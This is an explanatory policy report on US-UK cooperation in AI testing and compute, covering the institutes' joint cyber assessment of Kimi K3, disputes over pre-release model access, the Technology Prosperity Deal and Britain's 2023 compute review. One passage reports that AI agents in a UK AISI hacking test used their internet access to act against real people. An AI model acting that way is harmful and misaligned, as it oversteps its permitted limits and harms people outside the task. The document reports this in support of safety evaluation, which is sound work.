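The two institutes kept working together. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described working with both to find weaknesses in safeguards, and that month's Technology Prosperity Deal includes a clause on the institutes' partnership.

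The two institutes also did a good deal of work separately, especially on Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. In an evaluation published by NIST, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. In 2026 both institutes tested another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

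The two institutes' most recent joint test was of Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. They published their findings a week later, before the model's weights were due to be released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a single set of results under both names, whereas the 2024 reports presented the American and British findings separately.

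One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, identifies as one of AISI's own. An attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. The average results were:

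- the strongest American models: 28.5 steps
- Kimi K3: 17 steps
- GLM-5.2: 11 steps

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best two models did so six and seven times. The two bodies conclude from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The result shows that this can happen, at least on a network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

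The choice of tests may matter more to the partnership than the scores. The American institute put its name to results from a British test environment, which is about as close as the two bodies have visibly come to the "shared approach" of 2024. They also published quickly, but Kimi K3 was already on the market, so neither body needed the cooperation of an American company or the White House to test it.

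### Money, staff, computers and legal powers

The British institute, AISI, is the better funded of the two. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI in 2023, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI, which called itself "a startup in government", recruited more than 30 technical staff early on, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

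The American centre makes up some of the difference with help from other federal agencies, which for the o1 tests included the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. AISI has a similar relationship with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but the American agencies are far larger.

The institutes need their own chips mainly for research and for testing models with downloadable weights. AISI can use Britain's public supercomputers for this, and the American centre can work with the Energy Department, which has its own supercomputers. When the institutes test a closed model, the developer normally runs it on its own chips and the testers send it requests. Agent tests still use a lot of inference. Each attempt at "The Last Ones" may use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts can take a billion.

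Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, but the US government has powers over San Francisco companies such as Anthropic that the British government can't match. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after releasing them, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the controls (Willison, 2026).

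In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing at the end of September (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### The dispute over access in 2026

During 2026 the US government took a much larger part in deciding who could see new models. CAISI added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump ordered a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wide release. Soon afterwards the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a launch, although the process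 did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Only approved American organisations received the model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, Stan writes.

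An American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the time of the Mythos launch, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or nobody had enforced it.

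By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister.

### How durable the partnership is

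One reason to think the partnership will last is that it has survived political change in both countries. Since the ministers signed the memorandum, Britain has had three prime ministers and the United States has changed president. Both bodies have new names, and the American one has a new purpose in foreign policy. They still produced a joint report in July 2026, with more shared method than in 2024. The September dispute lasted weeks, and the White House's stated demand was to test first, which would have delayed British access without ending it. On 12 October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) again named the American centre as a partner.

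One practical reason to expect the partnership to continue is that the US benefits from it. The UK's AISI has built tests that the Americans use, and The Next Web quotes the view that AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart.

The opposing argument is that AISI depends on permission, because it gets access to an unreleased model only if the company agrees and the US government does not object. In September 2026 a single request from the White House put that access in doubt, and the memorandum contained no provision that Britain could invoke. Access resumed because a minister lobbied for it, which cannot be relied on to work again. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

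The institutes' shared methods and tests of public models have survived every political change so far, and they need little beyond the two staffs' willingness to talk. Britain's access to American models before release is much more fragile. It is also the part of the partnership Britain can least replace, because the strongest models are American and tests after release come too late to affect the release.

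A British law requiring tests would fix only some of this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then delay its launch there. Such a law would also put AISI at odds with its American partner, whose duties include resisting foreign regulation of American technology. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to pursue common international safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, while Trump argues that American developers should largely police themselves. AISI has stayed out of that argument, saying in its October post that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

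## The Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025

President Trump and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. Unlike the 2020 declaration, the deal covers computing power as well as research. The United States suspended it within three months because of disputes over tax, online safety and food standards, none of which the deal mentions. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the disputes were still unresolved in December.

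### The AI commitments

The memorandum, which the White House published in full, has parts on AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology, and a fourth on subjects such as research security and 6G. The AI part comes first and lists eight areas of work, but gives no dates, sums of money or amounts of computing time. The governments were more precise about nuclear power, where they aim to review reactor designs within two years, license sites within one, and stop relying on Russian fuel by the end of 2028.

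The deal starts with "flagship" research programmes that would use AI for science, especially in biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy. The American participants would be the Energy Department, NSF, the National Institutes of Health and ARPA-H, an agency that funds high-risk medical research. DSIT and UKRI would take part for Britain. The agencies would build models and datasets together and issue joint funding calls.

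The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "establishes" the research programme, but in the memorandum the governments only intend to establish it. Five months after the signing, Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told MPs that the two governments were still discussing governance and delivery timelines for the joint initiatives. He gave much the same answer in April. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries both answers, the first in *Trade Agreements* (2026).

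The governments also want joint projects to get computing time from the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national programmes that give researchers access to compute. The time would come through "existing peered processes", presumably each programme's existing peer review. Neither country would have to build a machine, reserve hours for foreign researchers or set up a joint committee. This is much less than the single shared resource that Wing and Wooldridge proposed in 2022.

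It also recreates a problem that the research funders had solved for grants. If a team in Boston and Leeds wants to train a model on cancer scans, the lead agency arrangement lets it send one proposal to one funder. For computing time, the Boston researchers would apply to NAIRR and the Leeds researchers to AIRR, and if only one application succeeded, the team would have half the compute it had planned on. One programme could avoid this by letting foreign partners use an award, but the memorandum leaves that decision to the programmes.

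An updated partnership between DSIT and the Energy Department would cover automated laboratories and "compute collaboration". The partnership could be more useful to British scientists than time on NAIRR, because the Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers. But DSIT has been broken up, so the Energy Department would probably have to deal with both BIST and the Cabinet Office.

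The department has been more ambitious with Japan. In June 2026 it announced a $1 billion partnership on the Genesis Mission, its programme to use AI in science, and its laboratories had already formed working groups with Japanese institutes, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). The British memorandum has no comparable sum.

On 14 September 2026 the British government announced a supercomputing partnership in fusion between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, one of the US Energy Department's laboratories. The partners plan to combine their expertise in AI, computing and fusion, a more limited commitment than sharing machines. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) presents the summit where they were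 due to sign as building on Britain's own fusion spending and a "golden age" nuclear deal with the United States. It is therefore uncertain how much the partnership owes to the memorandum's AI commitments, although it fits them closely.

The governments also intend to promote "U.S. and UK AI exports" of the "full stack", meaning chips, data centres and models, but they did not assign this to any agency. The leading chips and the strongest models are American, although the wording treats the two countries as equals. Kratsios, who signed the 2020 declaration and now heads the White House science office, described the deal on the day as the United States exporting its "world-class tech stack". American companies pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure.

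It is hard to say how much government promotion has added, because these companies were already selling to Britain. American policy has also sometimes restricted exports, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

The two AI testing institutes have produced the most results. In 2024 they promised to run a joint test but only to explore staff exchanges. The 2025 memorandum lists "exchanging talent" and adds work on measurement and standards, but it has no equivalent of the joint test. The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the governments were still arguing about trade. They did not need the new deal for this because their own partnership was already running. The deal also did not protect that partnership two months later, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models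 from AISI.

The other four areas are AI for space missions, regulation that favours innovation, secure infrastructure and AI hardware, and worker training. The space work is the most concrete. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop models for missions to the Moon and Mars.

### How the deal starts and stops

The memorandum creates no legal obligations and does not commit either government to spend money. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a law firm's analysis from the day after the signing, calls the memorandum "relatively light on detail" and notes that it does not require either government to make specific changes to its laws, policies or trade rules. When an MP asked about the memorandum's legal status in January 2026, Narayan described it as a "political and policy-level understanding", according to Parallel Parliament.

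Either government can end the deal by giving written notice. If the two governments can't agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice, twice the notice period in the 2017 science agreement. They can also change the text by a joint written decision. The deal has no procedure for suspension.

Unusually, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement the governments reached in May 2025. The governments did not define "substantive progress" or decide who would judge it, so each can judge for itself.

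The deadlines depend on the same clause. The governments intend to convene a ministerial working group within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and then every year. If these periods began at the signing, the group was due by 18 March 2026 and the first talks by 18 September 2026. But the memorandum has no fixed starting date, so a government can argue that the six months have not begun.

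This also affected oversight, because the group was supposed to supervise the joint initiatives. When an MP asked in October 2025 how DSIT was monitoring delivery, Narayan pointed to the future working group and the annual meetings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that in November he said DSIT and the energy department were jointly responsible for implementation and were working towards convening the group. MPs asked about its membership again in 2026. The answer of 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), refers to continuing "ministerial-level discussions" but does not mention a group.

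### The suspension of December 2025

The Economic Prosperity Deal was one of the first agreements any country reached with the United States after Trump threatened high tariffs worldwide. In principle it lowered some American tariffs on British goods, but the two governments were slow to carry it out. By December they had a framework for medicines, while talks on steel had stalled, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

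The New York Times reported that American officials were unhappy with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports, and the Financial Times reported that they also objected to British rules on industrial goods. The pause came a few weeks after Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, kept the digital services tax in her autumn Budget, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. British officials publicly confirmed the pause on 16 December. The same day, Kratsios wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

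British ministers replied that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax, and that the May agreement had already let in more American beef without lowering food standards. Starmer's spokesman called the talks "live negotiations" and would not discuss them in detail. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that officials suggested Washington was using the suspension as leverage.

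The start condition made the deal easy to use in this way. To leave, the United States would have had to give notice, and without an agreed date, notice on 16 December would have ended the deal only on 14 June 2026. American officials could pause it simply by finding that the trade talks had not progressed enough, even if they had no complaint about AI, nuclear power or quantum technology. A dispute about food could therefore delay a joint programme on cancer, although the research funders had no part in the dispute and could not settle it.

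Other research cooperation continued, because the memorandum does not change existing agreements. NSF and UKRI were still accepting lead agency applications in February 2026, and the testing institutes kept working together. The suspension stopped the new initiatives, which had no budget of their own and, in most cases, no timetable.

Narayan was asked on 19 January whether the deal had been suspended, and replied eight days later that the government looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership as quickly as we can", according to Parallel Parliament. DSIT avoided the word "suspended", but "resuming" suggests that work had stopped.

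### Restarted talks and the digital services tax

Talks resumed in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear power and fusion, according to *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion* (Miller, 2026). It made sense to start with nuclear power, where the memorandum has specific targets and regulators who can act on them. British ministers hosted senior American officials in London that spring for a meeting on quantum technology. In October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the revival "partial", with no agreement on online safety or the digital services tax.

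Britain introduced the tax in 2020. It takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million of it from British users, so most of the money comes from American firms such as Google and Amazon. IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* puts the annual yield at around £800 million, which at 2% implies taxable revenue of about £40 billion.

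The British government justifies the tax by arguing that these companies create value in Britain but pay tax on their profits elsewhere. The United States objects that the thresholds single out American companies. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over the tax, and in February 2025 his second warned that it would investigate and penalise foreign taxes and regulations that it considered discriminatory. Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government came close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs but kept it.

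The threats grew during 2026. In April Trump told reporters that he would "probably put a big tariff on the U.K." if it kept its digital tax, according to Alliance News' *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (2026). By the summer he was threatening tariffs of 100% on countries with digital taxes. In June, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat* that British business groups had warned that a dispute over technology companies could cost manufacturers billions. Manufacturers would pay the tariff even though they don't owe the tax, so the government has to weigh £800 million of revenue against losses in unrelated industries.

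Online safety may be harder to settle than the tax. Britain's Online Safety Act requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content, and Kirkwood thinks the American government may object to such rules even more than to the tax. It is also easier for governments to compromise on a tax rate than on whether a platform must remove something.

Food rules pose another difficulty because Britain also trades with the European Union. The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained in September 2026 that Britain had aligned with EU rules and closed its market to American goods. Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026) reports that he also argued this alignment was complicating efforts to expand the 2025 trade deal. If the American government judges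 "substantive progress" by how far Britain moves from EU rules, closer ties with the EU could delay an AI programme with the United States.

### The deal under Burnham

Before taking office in July 2026, Burnham indicated that he would enforce regulation more firmly and drop the "tech boosterism" of Starmer's government, but Kirkwood finds his record in office more mixed. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that in August his government signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax after the Trump administration warned that its 100% tariff threat was "not a bluff". Politico reported more cautiously that Britain would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, which could take a long time.

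In a letter of 21 September, however, British civil society groups urged Burnham and his chancellor to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026) reproduces the letter. Extending the tax would bring some of the companies that invest in British data centres into the dispute.

There are signs that American pressure has influenced other British decisions. Burnham reportedly dropped a planned "warehouse tax" for fear of a trade war with Trump (Armstrong, 2026, *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*). In early December the US State Department also objected to a proposal to make people who watch streaming services such as Netflix pay the BBC licence fee, saying it was "concerned" and opposed measures that discriminate against American companies (Sarkar, 2026, *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions*, an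 opinion column). Burnham has offered to talk about the digital services tax, but it was still in force on 4 December, so he had not made the concession that Washington has asked for most often.

Meanwhile, Britain has looked for technology partners elsewhere. In June Peter Kyle, then business and trade secretary, suggested a technology deal with the EU modelled on the US deal. Shepherd (2026) reports in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that a proposal for a UK-EU "digital partnership" covering AI and cybersecurity followed in November.

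### The defence partnership and the agreement with Norway

On 22 September 2026, in his first speech to the UN General Assembly, Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no further details. The partners, the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, plan to work on AI systems that both countries' forces can trust and use together, including at sea and in the air, according to *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026).

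The tax dispute was still open at the time, so the American government evidently does not hold back all cooperation on AI until it gets concessions on trade. Two defence offices can start with their own staff and budgets, and both countries' forces benefit if their systems work together. That same week, however, the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI became public.

Britain's next agreement on compute was with Norway. On 12 November 2026 Narayan, by then minister for AI, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, signed a statement of intent in Oslo to explore work on compute, defence, AI security, governance and research policy. The full text is in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

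The passage on compute covers "commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". This seems to mean that a private data centre in one country could house the other country's computers or run work for its public services. The ministers cite Norway's clean energy among the countries' complementary strengths. The two countries would also consider trying out each other's chips and new AI hardware.

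Whether a British-owned machine in Norway would count as sovereign compute depends on how Britain defines the term. The machine would fail DSIT's location test for sensitive applications, but it could still suit university researchers who want to train models.

The Norwegian statement is vaguer than the Technology Prosperity Deal about what the partners will do. It describes the subjects as "potential areas" and includes no joint research programme or timetable. Its operating terms are simpler, however.

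| | 2017 US-UK science agreement | Technology Prosperity Deal | UK-Norway statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| When it takes effect | On signature | Alongside "substantive progress" on the trade deal | No condition |
| Money | Separate arrangements | No commitment | Subject to available resources |
| How it ends | 90 days' notice | On an agreed date, or 180 days after notice | No procedure |

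The statement also assigns coordination to a named ministry in each country, BIST and Norway's digitalisation ministry, so officials can start without waiting for ministers to form a group. It names Taskforce RAID as the partner of Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. Either government could still let the work lapse, but a dispute over fish or tariffs would not automatically suspend it or give either side a clause to cite for suspending it.

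### Whether the bargain was unequal

Critics of the Technology Prosperity Deal think Britain gave up too much independence for too little in return. Fattahi (2025) argues in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that relying on the large American cloud companies for compute makes it hard to switch suppliers and puts control of British data at risk. He thinks the suspension exposed a weakness in Britain's post-Brexit strategy of attracting American investment while keeping its own rules. Kirkwood asks what Britain gains from the deal at all, and whether the government will trade away its power to regulate technology to revive the deal. She points out that companies have abandoned some of their pledges and that many people oppose the data centres the deal depends on.

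The British government's case for the deal rests mainly on investment. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that Kyle told a Brussels conference in June 2026 that the deal had led to £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity and that the two governments had negotiated it in three months. The American government argues that the deal spreads American technology and speeds up research, particularly on cancer and chronic disease.

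Kyle's figure is hard to accept as a measure of what the deal achieved. It is almost ten times the £31 billion companies pledged alongside the deal, so most of it must be something else. The companies also did not need a memorandum between governments to invest. When Washington suspended the deal, the BBC understood that their plans were unaffected, which suggests the investment did not depend on it. The same evidence weakens part of the critics' case, because Britain would probably rely on American cloud companies with or without the deal.

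The inequality is clearer in the start condition. Either government can formally use it to delay the joint programmes, but the United States had a list of British rules it wanted changed, while Britain had based much of its growth policy on American technology and had little to gain from a delay. So far, however, Britain has not given up any of the disputed rules. It signed no promise to change the tax or the Online Safety Act, and both are still in force. Its main loss has been time on research programmes that had no funding.

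The two governments could remove the condition by a joint written decision and leave the rest of the memorandum unchanged. Research agencies could then set up joint programmes and share computing time while the trade negotiations continued. The American government would be giving up leverage that it loses little by keeping, so Britain would probably have to offer something in return.

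## Britain's Future of Compute Review of 2023

Three years before the Technology Prosperity Deal, the British government set out to learn how much computing power the country needed. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, launched the Future of Compute Review on 13 June 2022, according to the UK Government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*. An official report of 2021 had already argued for continued public investment in large-scale computing. Sunak's review was broader and covered the compute "the entire economy" would need over the next decade, according to terms of reference quoted by The Stack. Published on 6 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, it was Britain's first broad assessment of its computing needs in the period of large AI models.

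Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google's vice president of research, led the review. His panel consisted of Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh University and Anne Trefethen of Oxford University. Some of the reviewers' employers stood to gain from higher spending on compute. Google sells cloud computing, and Edinburgh already ran the national supercomputer.

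The panel issued a call for evidence, questioned the directors of public computing facilities and drew on two earlier studies. It thanks 20 experts by name, including people from the Met Office, Rolls-Royce, Amazon's cloud business and two supercomputer manufacturers. *Future of compute review*, a submission from AI governance specialists, urged the government to manage the risks of compute-intensive AI. The panel in turn suggested research into ways of monitoring how people use large amounts of compute.

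### Tenth place in the Top500

The panel's main measure was the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers published every June and November. To enter, a machine's owner runs a test called LINPACK, in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The organisers rank machines by the highest speed they reach. A country's share is the combined score of its machines divided by the total for all 500.

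In November 2022 Britain had 1.3% of total computing capacity and ranked tenth, according to the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). In 2005 it had been level with Japan, behind only the United States. Britain's most powerful machine in 2022, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, fell six places that year to 28th. It reached 20 petaFLOP/s, compared with 1,102 petaFLOP/s for the leader, Frontier in Tennessee.

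The panel's introduction wrongly calls the 1.3% a share of "the global compute capacity". The list covers only machines whose owners enter them, and some owners run the test on a new machine but never submit the result (The Next Platform, 2025). China had several exascale-class machines by 2025 but no longer took part, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). It returned in June 2026 and took first place with LineShine, as James (2026) reported in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Its return lowered every other country's share, even though no country had lost computing capacity. The panel knew about the problem, since it wrote that China had already deployed exascale machines, but its table of the most powerful systems has no Chinese entry.

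Most commercial AI clusters are also missing from the ranking. By the panel's figures, Leonardo, an Italian public machine with about 14,000 Nvidia A100 chips, came fourth with 175 petaFLOP/s, while Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022. A single machine with that many chips, each running at Leonardo's speed per chip, would have reached about 270 petaFLOP/s and taken fourth place. The top five were all public machines. Cloud capacity is mostly absent as well, although the panel found that almost all businesses using AI rely on the cloud.

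This gap has grown since. By late 2025, five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the Russian trade report *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

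The Top500 list ranks the machines it includes by 64-bit speed, which matters little for AI training. LineShine, which leads the list, has no GPUs. The Top500 organisers also publish a mixed-precision ranking, which they consider more relevant to AI (TOP500, *El Capitan retains #1 as JUPITER becomes Europe’s first exascale system*, 2025). In November 2026 the American machine El Capitan led that ranking with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, about nine times its score on the main test.

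So the list was a reasonable guide to how well Britain could equip climate scientists and physicists, but the government could not use it to judge how Britain stood in AI.

### A better measure of the AI shortage

The panel also counted the chips available for AI. British researchers had access to 984 A100s on public machines at three facilities, plus 504 chips of an older model. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the 984 A100s were equivalent to roughly 310 H100s.

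The panel gave the example of scientists at Imperial College London and DeepMind who had used neural networks to calculate the behaviour of molecules, with a grant of 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer. That many hours would have occupied every public A100 in Britain for 36 days. Another researcher reported getting six times as many GPU-hours from EU machines as they could get in Britain.

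Public machines were also nearly full. ARCHER2 had averaged 88% use since its launch, and all time on Cambridge's CSD3 was allocated six months ahead. Anything above 80% is close to the practical maximum, because jobs rarely fit together well enough to fill a machine. This is good evidence that computing time was rationed, but it doesn't show how much more compute was worth buying, because most researchers use these computers for free and people will usually find a use for something free.

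American supercomputers already met some of Britain's need. Since 2010, British researchers had taken part in 5% of the projects in INCITE, a US Energy Department programme that grants time on the department's largest supercomputers. The panel wanted Britain to keep this access and consider buying machines jointly with other countries, but only to supplement its own machines.

### The recommendations and what happened to them

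The panel made ten recommendations. Several, on skills, security and cloud purchasing, are too general for anyone to say whether the government carried them out. The ones with numbers or dates are easier to track.

| Recommendation | Panel's deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 "top-spec" chips | Summer 2023 | Exceeded in 2025, when the full Isambard-AI opened with 5,448 |
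| A first machine of at least 250 petaFLOP/s, ready for expansion to exascale | 2023 | Not built in this form |
| A full exascale computer (at least 10¹⁸ operations a second) | 2026 | Under construction, due in early 2028 |
| A roadmap for carrying out a ten-year plan | Spring 2024 | Published in July 2025 |
| A national coordinating body | 2024 | Partly met by a national centre in Edinburgh, named in July 2025 |

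The government responded quickly at first. On the day of publication it told Parliament that it would carry out two of the most important recommendations immediately, according to Hansard. Nine days later Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, announced £900 million in his Budget. Computer Weekly reports that the Budget document quoted ARCHER2's 28th place, which suggests the ranking helped get the Treasury's attention. But a week after the Budget, George Freeman, a science minister, told an MP that the investment was "subject to business case approval", according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023).

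The AI Research Resource (AIRR) fared best. The panel had based its figure of 3,000 "top-spec" chips on existing supply, foreign investment and the size of recent training runs. French researchers had trained BLOOM, a large language model, on 384 A100s in about four months, and could have done it in 16 days with 3,000. But the panel published no calculation for its figure, and "top-spec" could have meant either the A100 or the new H100, which was three times as fast. The panel also mentioned Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need about 100,000 such chips to compete with private laboratories. The government eventually spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, according to The Next Web (2025).

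Isambard-AI also came close to the panel's target for a first exascale phase, although the government had bought it for AI. It reached 216.5 petaFLOP/s in the LINPACK test, according to TOP500's *University of Bristol*. It ranked 11th in 2025, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI is 11th fastest supercomputer in the world*, which improved Britain's standing in a list of scientific supercomputers. The exascale computer was a separate project, which the government planned for a different city.

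Coordination has advanced less. The panel wanted an expert authority to update the national plan, survey users and monitor supply and demand. In July 2025 the government instead named EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, the first National Supercomputing Centre, according to the University of Edinburgh's *University named UK's first National Supercomputing Centre*. EPCC's director now chairs the group buying the next national machine, a role the centre did not have in earlier purchases. But EPCC runs one site and receives public money for it, so it is badly placed to judge how much other sites should get. A year after naming EPCC, the government broke up DSIT, the department that had published the roadmap.

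### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh to host the exascale computer. Labour won the July 2024 election, and in August the new government cancelled the project along with £500 million of further spending on AIRR. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it.

The project returned ten months later, when the UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* announced up to £750 million in the Spending Review of June 2025. UKRI (2026) put the budget for the computing system itself at £300–330 million including VAT, less than half of that amount.

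In November 2025 EPCC still hoped to have the computer working by mid-2027 (EPCC (2025)). UKRI had planned to start the supply contract in September 2026. But at the end of July 2026 it exempted the contract from the Procurement Act, citing government guidance on national security, and dropped the process it had planned under the Act. The UK Government's *PPN 025 Protecting the UK’s national security through public procurement* lists AI as a critical sector but requires buyers to justify each exemption. The competition is continuing outside the Act, so the public may learn less about how UKRI picks the winner.

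Builders began work in June 2026 and had finished the steel frame by 22 September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC expects UKRI to name the supplier in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. The machine will rely on GPUs and can draw up to 24 MW. It should reach at least one exaFLOP/s, about 50 times ARCHER2's speed, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026).

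By then, one exaFLOP/s will be less remarkable. In November 2026, only five machines on the Top500 list had reached that speed, and the fifth, Germany's JUPITER, ran at almost exactly one exaFLOP/s. Had Britain met the panel's 2026 deadline, its computer would have been about as fast as JUPITER.

The delay has also left a gap, because UKRI chose to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, more than a year before its successor arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, calls the decision inexplicable in the centre's autumn newsletter (EPCC (2026)). ARCHER2 had about 4,000 users when the panel reported. Some of them can move to the National Compute Resources, a group of smaller machines led by four universities. The University of Edinburgh expected these to be ready by autumn 2026 (*‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*). Parsons sees one benefit in the wait, since it has given scientists time to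 adapt commonly used software to GPUs.

### How well the panel's methods held up

The chip count has held up better than the rest of the review. The review counted chips that AI researchers could use and named the facilities, and anyone could repeat the count a year later. The panel was also right to treat AI as a separate need, because if the government had relied only on the exascale computer, AI researchers would still be waiting for it.

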